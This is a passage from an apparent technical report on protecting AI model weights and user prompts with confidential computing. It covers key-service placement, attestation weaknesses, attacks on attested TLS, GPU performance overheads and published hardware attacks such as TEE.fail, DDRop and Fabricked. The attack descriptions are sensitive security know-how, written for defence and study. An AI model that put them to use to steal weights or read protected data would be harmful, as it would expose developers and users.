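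Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) adapts the design to accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. The loader runs in a separate VM, and the rest of the inference server uses it as if it were an accelerator. Most of the serving software therefore has no access to the weights and can change frequently. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. A security component called a Trusted Platform Module records a hash of each stage of start-up, and a key server checks the hashes.

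This reduces the amount of code that Anthropic has to trust, but not the number of companies. Anthropic presented the design as early research and wrote that it would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. The design could be extended to support safety by having the loader refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier had signed the request. A request that arrived by a route without filters would then get no answer, although the developer would still need to show that the classifier works.

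### Where the key service sits

All of these checks take place in the KMS, so whoever controls it can bypass them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, often with built-in checks of TEE reports | The provider, or an attacker with the owner's administrator account, can change the rules |
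| A machine that belongs to the model owner | Keys and rules are outside the cloud account | The connection crosses an outside network, and the owner must build secure key storage and report checks |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The owner must still build the service, and some TEEs have no lasting storage |

In their example of an attack on the cloud provider's service, a developer keeps encrypted weights in an Amazon Web Services storage bucket, and a policy in Amazon's KMS allows decryption only for the approved loader. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the weights and looks up which key encrypted them. The attacker has no approved loader, so a decryption request would fail. But an administrator can edit the policy, so the attacker adds a rule that allows their own account to decrypt, and the KMS then decrypts for them.

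In this example, the attestation requirement was a setting that the attacker had permission to change, so they did not have to break the TEE or forge a report. A security review should therefore treat permission to edit the key policy as equivalent to permission to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key. Logs may reveal a theft, but a thief needs to decrypt the weights only once. For especially risky models, the two companies suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights, which could also help an operator keep a stopped model from restarting.

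Moving the KMS to the developer's own machine protects against a hostile cloud company and a stolen cloud account. An insider who administers the new machine may still be able to change its rules or software, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the move eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy seems too strong.

RAND's SL4 and SL5 require the encryption key to be generated and kept inside a TEE, which effectively means putting the KMS there. A TEE without persistent storage would have to run continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory, where a crash could destroy them. If training ends on ordinary servers, the finished weights also exist there unencrypted, so a thief would have little reason to attack the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE.

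### Why a valid report doesn't mean harmless code

Attestation shows which code is running. If the approved loader contains a flaw, or a line that copies every prompt to a log, its measurement will still match the reference value. Similarly, a matching hash can show that a server loaded the weights the developer tested, but not how the model behaves.

A report can also omit something that affects what the code does. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the VM read some of its settings after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used the LD_PRELOAD setting, which makes Linux load extra code into a program, to run spying software inside the TEE without changing the attestation report.

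Meta also hadn't included the ACPI tables in the measurement. The hypervisor supplies these tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have described fake devices with access to the VM's protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables during start-up. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

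Trail of Bits expected other systems to have similar flaws, and at least one did. Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, runs applications in confidential VMs. GitLab Advisory Database's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes how a malicious host could put a small program into the ACPI tables. The VM's Linux kernel would then run the program, allowing the host to execute any code inside the VM.

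### From source code to the approved image

Someone has to read the loader's source code before approving its hash, to check that the loader doesn't leak the developer's weights or users' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the developer and the cloud company share ownership of the code, or publish it so users can inspect it too.

Reviewers who read the source also need to confirm that the compiled version the processor runs was built from it, because whoever compiles it could add something. An attacker who has taken over the build server could do so without the developer's knowledge. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, so reviewers can build it themselves and compare its hash with that of the published file. Every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling its container and packaging the final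 image. Otherwise reviewers have to compare the compiled program with its source using binary analysis tools, or rely on an outside group that has checked it.

Reproducible builds don't reveal flaws in the source code or in a third-party library that everyone includes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise developers to start from an empty image and add only what the loader needs. They also recommend vetting the build tools, and cite a 2016 demonstration in which an enclave's build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection that an attacker could have tampered with.

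Meta adds a log of the software it releases. The internet company Cloudflare records the hash of each version, and WhatsApp accepts a server only if its software appears in the log. Meta therefore can't give one user a special version without leaving an entry that others may find. Meta says it will release the programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and system prompts private. The log lacks the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders detect a deleted entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it intact. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

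### Debug mode and old images

TEEs often have a debug mode that lets engineers inspect a running program. The host can use it too, so a KMS must refuse to release keys to a TEE with debugging on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the loader can decrypt weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. The KMS can check the setting in the attestation report, but it may not detect a later change. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes a software attack, disclosed in 2026, in which a malicious cloud host could turn on debugging after attestation and forge whole reports.

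Old software is a more ordinary problem. After a developer releases a fix for a flaw in the loader, the old version still runs in a genuine TEE and still produces a valid report. If its hash remains on the KMS's list, an attacker who controls a host can start the old loader, obtain the key and exploit the flaw to extract the weights. The developer therefore has to remove the old hash as well as install the new version.

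Meta limits this risk with expiry dates. Approval lasts for weeks for the base VM image and months for a model. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a host can't keep using an old list for long. Checking these dates requires a trustworthy clock, so the VM gets the time from an authenticated source and then keeps time with a counter in the AMD chip that the hypervisor can't alter.

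A TEE may be open to reuse even if its software is current. Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) showed in *SinClave* that several TEE frameworks measured a program only when it started, so an attacker could take a TEE that had passed attestation and use it for a different purpose. They argued that a measurement must be complete and recent.

### Connections diverted to another machine

An attestation report identifies software and a processor, but a user also needs to know whose server they are connected to. Ordinary websites identify themselves through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, using a certificate that links the site's name to its key. Some confidential computing systems replace that certificate with the attestation report.

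*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and found that neither verified the server's identity. An attacker on the network could therefore redirect a connection to any server, anywhere, that ran the same software in a TEE. If the lawyer from the earlier example used such a service, every check on the connection would pass, but the contract would be exposed if the attacker had already broken into that other TEE, perhaps because it was in the attacker's own building. One compromised TEE could endanger every user of the protocol. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), a software conference in Brussels, attribute the attack to the missing certificate and the absence of the server's name from the measurement.

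The same reasoning applies to the weights. If a KMS accepts the approved loader on any genuine processor, a thief with a copy of the encrypted weights can run the loader on their own server, obtain the key and take as long as they need to attack the hardware. A KMS for valuable weights should therefore also check that the processor belongs to an approved data centre.

In a related attack, the attacker relays a genuine report. They intercept a new connection and forward the client's nonce to a real TEE, which returns a valid report containing its one-time public key. If the attacker has also obtained the matching private key, they can complete the connection themselves and read everything the client sends. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways to tie the report to the connection while TLS is still setting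 it up. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found that all seven failed. In their view, this is because none of the seven includes the secret that the two ends of the connection share.

The affected vendors have responded in different ways. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, published a security advisory in March 2026 for the flaw, which received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In *TLS and TEEs*, its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding but stress that the attacker must first extract the private key from the TEE. They plan to tie the report more closely to the connection. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. Privasys abandoned the method in September and now performs attestation after TLS has set up the connection, as Sardar and colleagues recommend.

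Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. Meta's October white paper describes a report tied to the client's nonce and the server's public key, one of the seven combinations they found insecure. However, Meta has begun to publish the identities of its authorised servers in the external log. If WhatsApp rejects processors that aren't in the log, an attacker couldn't divert a connection to a machine outside Meta, but could still carry out a relay attack with a private key stolen from one of Meta's own servers.

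How serious this is depends on how easily the private key can leak. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is fair, and a developer can fix a protocol without replacing chips. But an attacker might obtain the key without reading the TEE's memory. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could supply predictable numbers instead of random ones while reporting success. An attacker could then guess a key made from those numbers. Sardar and colleagues don't show that this flaw exposed any particular service.

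Several papers propose fixes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a tool that holds back the client's data until it has verified the attestation report against the current connection. The tool requires no changes to the application. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the private key with an SVSM, a more privileged layer inside the confidential VM.

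### Stolen ciphertext and quantum computers

Attestation controls who receives the key today, but a thief can copy the encrypted weights and keep them until they can be decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The thief might eventually break into the KMS, exploit a new weakness in the cipher, or gain access to a powerful quantum computer. A long delay reduces the harm from stolen weights, since weights that take 15 years to decrypt will probably be far behind the models of that time, but a client's medical history or a state secret in a recorded prompt could still do harm.

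AES with a 256-bit key, a common choice for encrypting files, should remain hard for quantum computers to break, but a large one could break the older public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves. In the key release described above, the KMS encrypts the data key with the loader's one-time public key. If that key uses an older method, a thief who stole the encrypted weights and recorded the exchange could later work out the private key from the public one, recover the data key and decrypt the weights. Deleting the private key after use wouldn't prevent this. TLS would add a second layer of protection only if it used a quantum-resistant method.

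Post-quantum replacements exist, but the migration to them is incomplete. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Major browsers already combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both. This is sensible because cryptographers are still testing the mathematical problems ML-KEM depends on.

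Confidential computing has further to go in adopting post-quantum cryptography. Meta's October 2026 white paper still specifies an elliptic-curve key for the certificates that carry its attestation reports. That key is used only for signing, so breaking it years later wouldn't reveal old messages. Signatures still need replacing before attackers have quantum computers, because attackers could then forge reports and use them to request keys from a KMS. Replacing key exchange is more urgent, because thieves can record exchanges now and break them later. If a developer learns that someone has copied the encrypted weights, it can destroy the old keys, but this won't protect the stolen copy if the thief also recorded a key exchange that a quantum computer could break.

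## What confidential computing costs and which chips offer it

Confidential mode slows a model down, so a developer needs more GPUs to serve the same users. The usual measure is throughput, the number of tokens a system generates per second. A 3% loss of throughput requires about 3% more GPUs, but a 35% loss requires 54% more. Researchers have measured losses of both sizes on the same type of GPU, and the difference came mostly from the serving software.

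### Paired tests on eight B200 GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same GPUs and with identical model files, changing only whether the GPUs' confidential mode and the confidential VM were used. Their company, Confidential.ai, works in confidential computing, so it has an interest in low overhead figures. They assumed the protection works and didn't test whether an attacker could get past it.

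| Workload | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- |
| One GPU, patched software | About 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs sharing a model of 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs sharing the same model | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The low figures for shared models apply to fairly long answers of 2,048 tokens. When Asad and Grunseid cut the answers to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. Writing a short summary of a long contract, as in the lawyer's example, is therefore one of the cases with a larger loss. In a separate test on four GPUs, with some optimisations turned off, the loss was 14.5% for requests with about 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output.

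### Where the time goes

The GPU itself still calculates at almost full speed. The delays arise when commands or data cross an encrypted connection.

The CPU directs the GPU by sending it commands, each of which starts a small program called a kernel. Generating a token can take hundreds of these commands. In confidential mode they travel through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one command took 15.7 microseconds in this mode, compared with 3.45 outside it.

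The GPU also has to return each new token to the CPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program that requested it, leaving the GPU idle. This delay explains the 34 to 39% losses in the table, which Asad and Grunseid measured with SGLang, an open-source serving program. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time in confidential mode and 74% without it. The patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

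When several GPUs share a model, they also exchange intermediate results for every token. Encryption slowed the links between the B200s by roughly 10 to 18% and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, suspect that the delay on small messages comes mainly from a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's closed firmware rather than from encryption. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and nearly as much, 9 to 13, on H200s, a Hopper model whose links between GPUs are unencrypted. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference and incurs this delay on every token it serves.

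### A worked example

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one decoding step, the work of generating the next token, for eight requests at once. The program sends the GPU 181 commands. A step took 2.64 milliseconds without protection and 6.36 with it, a rise of 3.7 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds per command, the expected rise is smaller:

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

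The paper doesn't explain the remaining 1.5 milliseconds. Each command would have to take an extra 20.5 microseconds to account for the whole rise, which is plausible. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one protected group. Verma and Drean measured an extra 18.6 microseconds on a B300, which would add 3.4 milliseconds over 181 commands. The copy that returns the token seems too short to matter, since it took only about 5 microseconds in a shorter version of the test.

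A second run of the same program supports this explanation. It used a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of commands once and then replays them all with a single command. With the whole step in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, about 4%. The unexplained 1.5 milliseconds also disappeared, so it probably came from submitting commands too.

Real serving software rarely fits a whole step into one graph. vLLM, another open-source program, splits the graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 commands to submit per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a nine-billion-parameter model on it, each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer with protection, close to the 2.2 milliseconds that 185 commands would add at 12 microseconds each. The delay per command evidently varies between set-ups, so a developer should measure it before planning capacity. Larger batches reduce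 the relative slowdown, because one set of commands then serves more users.

### Disagreement about the cause

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work at the confidential computing company Phala, attribute the slowdown from confidential computing to small copies from the CPU to the GPU. In the case they studied most closely, a B300 running vLLM lost 26% of its throughput. They traced nearly all of the slowdown to 1,138 copies, which took about 1.4 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. They also tested command submission and ruled it out as the cause.

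However, their test already used CUDA graphs, so it had fewer commands to slow down. NVIDIA says command submission is often the larger source of overhead in inference, and Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the software.

Software changes help in either case. Yin and Wang reduced the loss from 21% to 9% by changing one vLLM setting so that the program stopped trying to overlap copies with other work. They put the remaining loss from protection at about 1%, but that figure compares the protected GPU with an unprotected one slowed by the same setting. A developer deciding whether to turn protection on would compare it with the fastest unprotected option, which gives the 9% loss. Most of their B300 results come from single runs.

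NVIDIA ran its own test on B300s, using serving software with the main fixes. The headline claim is that confidential mode keeps 98% of performance, but the results table shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, broadly in line with Asad and Grunseid's findings. Verma and Drean found larger losses for training, from 18 to 32%. The largest were in runs that update only a small part of the model, because there is less calculation to spread the fixed delays over.

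### Earlier results on Hopper GPUs

The 2025 measurements on H100s vary just as widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4 to 8% loss of throughput for a seven-billion-parameter model on one H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 31 to 41% when one H100 switched between three models (throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection). The second loss is larger because each switch sends a new set of weights through the encrypted staging buffers.

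A developer can reduce loading time by changing the loader. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model into a protected B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader, and in 8.4 seconds with a loader that ran several encrypted transfers in parallel. Faster loading makes it more practical to restart a service after a failure or a security update.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest slowdown, with training on four GPUs taking 8.68 times as long on average. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for this setup, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own software. Verma and Drean later tested eight real H200s and measured a performance loss of 18 to 32%, so the emulation is a poor guide to the finished product.

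More recent tests on Hopper GPUs also found substantial overhead for inference. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a rented H100. Throughput fell by about 15% and 17.5%, and the first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, reported an overhead of 63% on an H200 handling one request at a time, and 35% at 64 requests.

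The low figures on Blackwell therefore seem to come more from better software than from better hardware. A faster GPU can make the relative loss larger, because it shortens the calculations but not the encrypted transfers. With the same vLLM software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

### What developers lose besides speed

Confidential mode stops NVIDIA's profiler from tracing individual kernels, so engineers have to diagnose slow performance from the CPU side. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's usual timing function could return negative values. Serving software often compares the speed of several versions of a kernel to find the fastest, and it may choose a slower one unless it switches to another clock.

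Confidential computing also slows some research tools. Verma and Drean mention that some interpretability software, which examines a model's internal values, couldn't use CUDA graphs, so each command incurred the full overhead. A developer who wants to study or monitor a model this way inside a protected system may need extra capacity.

Some functions that connect GPUs stop working in confidential mode. The switches between GPUs can't send one message to several GPUs at once, so software has to use a slower method. Network cards still can't read GPU memory directly, which limits traffic between servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 servers, compared with 40 without protection. Many large services process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, so they have to move the KV cache between the two quickly. Asad and Grunseid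 expect this design to be harder to run in confidential mode, but they didn't measure it.

Confidential computing barely affects power use or available memory. The B200s drew no more power with protection on, and sometimes less because they were idle more often. The driver reserved 0.7 GB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory.

### Which accelerators offer comparable protection

NVIDIA appears to be the only major maker whose AI chips have their own confidential mode. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, surveys most other chips using their makers' public documents. The post seems to date from early 2026, so some of these companies may have added features since.

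| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | Protection around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Confidential mode and attestation | Confidential VM on the CPU |
| AMD Instinct | No isolated area of its own | Can join an AMD confidential VM over an encrypted link |
| Google TPU v7 | Secure boot, but no confidential mode | Confidential VMs on the CPU |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No equivalent to NVIDIA's mode | AWS's Nitro isolation, and attestation before the weights are decrypted |
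| OpenAI Jalapeño | None announced | None announced |

The evidence that Google's TPUs lack confidential computing is fairly direct. A Google representative told elsiejang1 at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support it, and that more demand might put it on the roadmap. The evidence against Trainium is weaker, because the survey relies on its lack of encrypted memory, and NVIDIA's H100 supports confidential computing without encrypting its memory. Another chipmaker could do the same with a firewall, encrypted transfers and attestation.

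AMD's encrypted link uses SEV-TIO, the company's version of Trusted I/O, so AMD's protection depends more on the CPU and the link than NVIDIA's does.

Laboratories are also designing their own chips. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, and planned to first deploy it by the end of the year. The announcement describes the chip's speed and power use but not whether it supports confidential computing.

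NVIDIA's protection has gaps of its own when customers share a group of linked GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer on a B300 server can verify the GPUs but not the host software that programs the switches between them. The customer therefore has to trust the operator to set up those connections correctly.

### Fleets with several kinds of chip

Large developers rarely depend on one chipmaker. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic uses Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA GPUs. If a developer runs the same model on all its chips, a thief can take the weights from the least protected machine. Protecting 90% of the fleet might then do little to stop a capable attacker.

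User data is different because a prompt normally reaches only the machines that process it. A developer that protects 90% of its capacity could process roughly 90% of prompts on protected machines, or send all the sensitive ones there.

A developer can restrict its most valuable model to protected chips by setting its key management service to release the decryption key only to machines with those chips. That leaves fewer chips to run the model on, and elsiejang1 notes that the rule becomes harder to maintain as a fleet grows more varied. The developer can instead run the model on other machines too and protect them by different means, such as using dedicated servers in locked rooms. It then has to show that those measures would stop the same attackers, because an attacker can target the least secure place that holds the weights.

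## Attacks that break the hardware boundary

Even a server with every protection turned on has weaknesses that a developer must plan for. Since September 2025, researchers have published several attacks on Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs. Some require a small device next to the server's memory, and others need only control of the host's software. All of them target the CPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the CPU, so breaking the CPU's protection can defeat the GPU's too.

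The physical attacks use an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Server memory comes on removable circuit boards called modules, so an attacker can plug the interposer into a memory slot and the module into the interposer. Only ciphertext passes through the interposer, but two shortcuts in the encryption let the attacker exploit it without the key.

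### Two shortcuts in memory encryption

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, which means that the same inputs always give the same result. The inputs are the key, the physical address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Because the address is an input, the same data looks different in different places. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical both times. In this toy memory of three cells, a program stores a "yes" or a "no" in each cell, and the codes are the ciphertext:

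| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7C (yes) | E1 (yes) | 40 (no) |
| 2 | 93 (no) | E1 (yes) | 40 (no) |
| 3 | 7C (yes) | 2B (no) | 40 (no) |

An attacker at the interposer sees only the codes, but can tell that cell 1 changed and then changed back. If the attacker knows that the program always starts by writing "yes" to cell 1, they can infer that 7C means "yes" there and read that cell from then on. Wilke showed in a thesis on Intel's and AMD's TEEs that an attacker can learn about the data by watching for changes in the ciphertext.

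This method works best on cells that hold one of a few possible values. It would be a poor way to copy a contract or a trillion weights, and a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory, which the interposer can't read. Cryptographic keys are a better target because programs that use them often read from small tables of known values.

The other shortcut is the lack of a freshness check. The processor keeps no record of which value it wrote last, so old ciphertext passes as current. Suppose cell 2 records whether outsiders may read a page of memory. The processor tries to change it from "open" to "locked", but an attacker blocks the write:

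| State of the memory | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the write | 58 | B3 (open) | 0D |
| After a normal write | 58 | 6A (locked) | 0D |
| After a blocked write | 58 | B3 (open) | 0D |

The next time the processor reads cell 2, B3 decrypts without error and the page is still open. A checksum stored next to the data wouldn't help, because the old checksum matches the old data.

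Both shortcuts were deliberate. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects part of a program rather than a whole VM, originally ran on PCs. That version varied the encryption at every write, according to *TEE Anchor*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version gave up such guarantees to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

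### TEE.fail: forged proof of protection

The first two attacks targeted DDR4, an older type of server memory. WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, read ciphertext from SGX machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a key that let them forge attestation reports. Battering RAM, a $50 device, made two addresses point to the same location in memory. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates at startup, but the device could create them later, as its designers told The Hacker News (2025).

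TEE.fail followed on 28 October 2025 and extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built their interposer from second-hand parts using tweezers and simple soldering irons. It also cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier describes it as a three-minute attack in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

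The interposer could observe only one memory channel, and a server that runs TDX has at least 16. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the observed channel. They also made the processor fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache. Finally, they controlled the protected program's execution to match each read to a step in the calculation.

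The researchers attacked an Intel program that holds a key unique to each machine. This key certifies the machine's other attestation keys, and every SGX and TDX report depends on it. To sign something, the program picks a secret one-time number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. For speed, it splits *k* into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table of precomputed results. The researchers worked out the ciphertext of every table entry, as with "yes" and "no" in the toy memory, then watched which entries the program read to recover *k* piece by piece.

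One signature is enough, because of how elliptic-curve signatures work. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is the hash of the message and *d* is the secret signing key, then

s = (z + r·d) / k

where all the arithmetic is modulo a known prime. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to d = (s·k − z) / r and calculate the key.

The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. With its key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for SGX or TDX software that wasn't running in a TEE.

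The researchers then defeated NVIDIA's attestation without needing a flaw in the GPU. They combined a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The GPU report had a valid NVIDIA signature and did not identify the CPU the GPU was attached to. Software in the confidential VM normally checks its own GPU, but the CPU report was forged, so nothing had made that check.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A lawyer who submitted a contract to such a chat service would have received valid-looking proof of privacy, even though the operator could read the contract.

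A thief with a copy of the encrypted weights could probably obtain the decryption key in the same way. A KMS that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept the forged report and send the key to an ordinary computer.

Better protection for Intel's attestation key wouldn't be enough. The researchers also took a private key directly from an SGX program used by Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential VM. These processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it made no difference because an interposer reads the memory traffic directly.

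### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an interposer can also alter the contents of a DDR5 server's memory. The interposer exploits the missing freshness check by discarding selected writes. It makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and blocks the error signal that would alert the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, as in the second toy memory.

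The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting development and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the host's software. After installing DDRop, they can carry out the rest of the attack in software without returning to the machine.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes to take over page tables on Intel's TDX, which determine which physical memory each VM can use. Intel's trusted firmware encrypts these tables and fills each new one with empty entries. The interposer discards those writes, leaving in place data that the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the server. This step worked every time, but what the attacker can do next depends on which of TDX's two integrity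 modes is on.

In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite another customer's control data, which includes the setting for debug mode. The attacker doesn't have that customer's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original control data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

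The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, stops attackers from tampering with data under another VM's key. But they can still alter their own VM's data, including its launch measurement. An attacker can start a VM with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of an approved VM. Intel's firmware then issues a valid report for the backdoored VM. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack doesn't involve stealing a signing key. The report comes from a genuine processor that may well be in an approved data centre.

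The results on AMD are weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues could make an SEV-SNP VM continue with old contents chosen by the attacker, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also calls the effect on AMD "more limited". However, TEE.fail works against AMD and several recent software attacks affect only AMD, so these results don't make it the safer choice overall.

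### Fabricked: a similar failure without a device

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) describes the best-known of these software attacks. It assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware but never physically touches the server. SEV-SNP was supposed to resist this kind of attacker.

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records who may use each page of memory. AMD's security processor fills in this table at start-up. Its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, AMD's internal network between processor cores, memory and devices. The motherboard firmware sets some of the network's routes and is then supposed to have the security processor lock them.

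Schlüter and colleagues modified the firmware so that it never made this request. They found that the network checked device routes before memory routes for the security processor's requests. They added a device route that covered the table's addresses, so the processor's writes to the table went to a place where nothing received them. Start-up finished without an error, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

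As in DDRop, a protective write disappears and the system continues as if it had succeeded. Controlling the table let the researchers turn on debugging in a running confidential VM and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers tested it on one Zen 5 server and didn't try it on a commercial cloud, partly because faulty firmware might have ruined a rented machine.

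AMD could fix this flaw with new firmware, unlike the weaknesses in memory encryption. The researchers reported it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for its server processors, dated between 26 November and 15 December, months before the public disclosure. AMD also gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require in an attestation report.

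The fix didn't end attacks on this part of the design. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, made the security processor write values the attacker had chosen. *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, describes how to redirect the security processor's traffic to a device the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card because it could return the expected values if the security processor checked its writes. Needing a graphics card is unlikely to be much of an obstacle in an AI data centre. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, including with ciphertext hiding on, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD released part of the fix for Mior in August 2026 and planned to send server makers the rest in December.

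Skyfall, disclosed in the same week of November, reads data left in the processor after the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start. Its discoverers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had modified the VM to pause when the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could find that moment by stepping through the VM's execution. A key that decrypts model weights would be a natural target.

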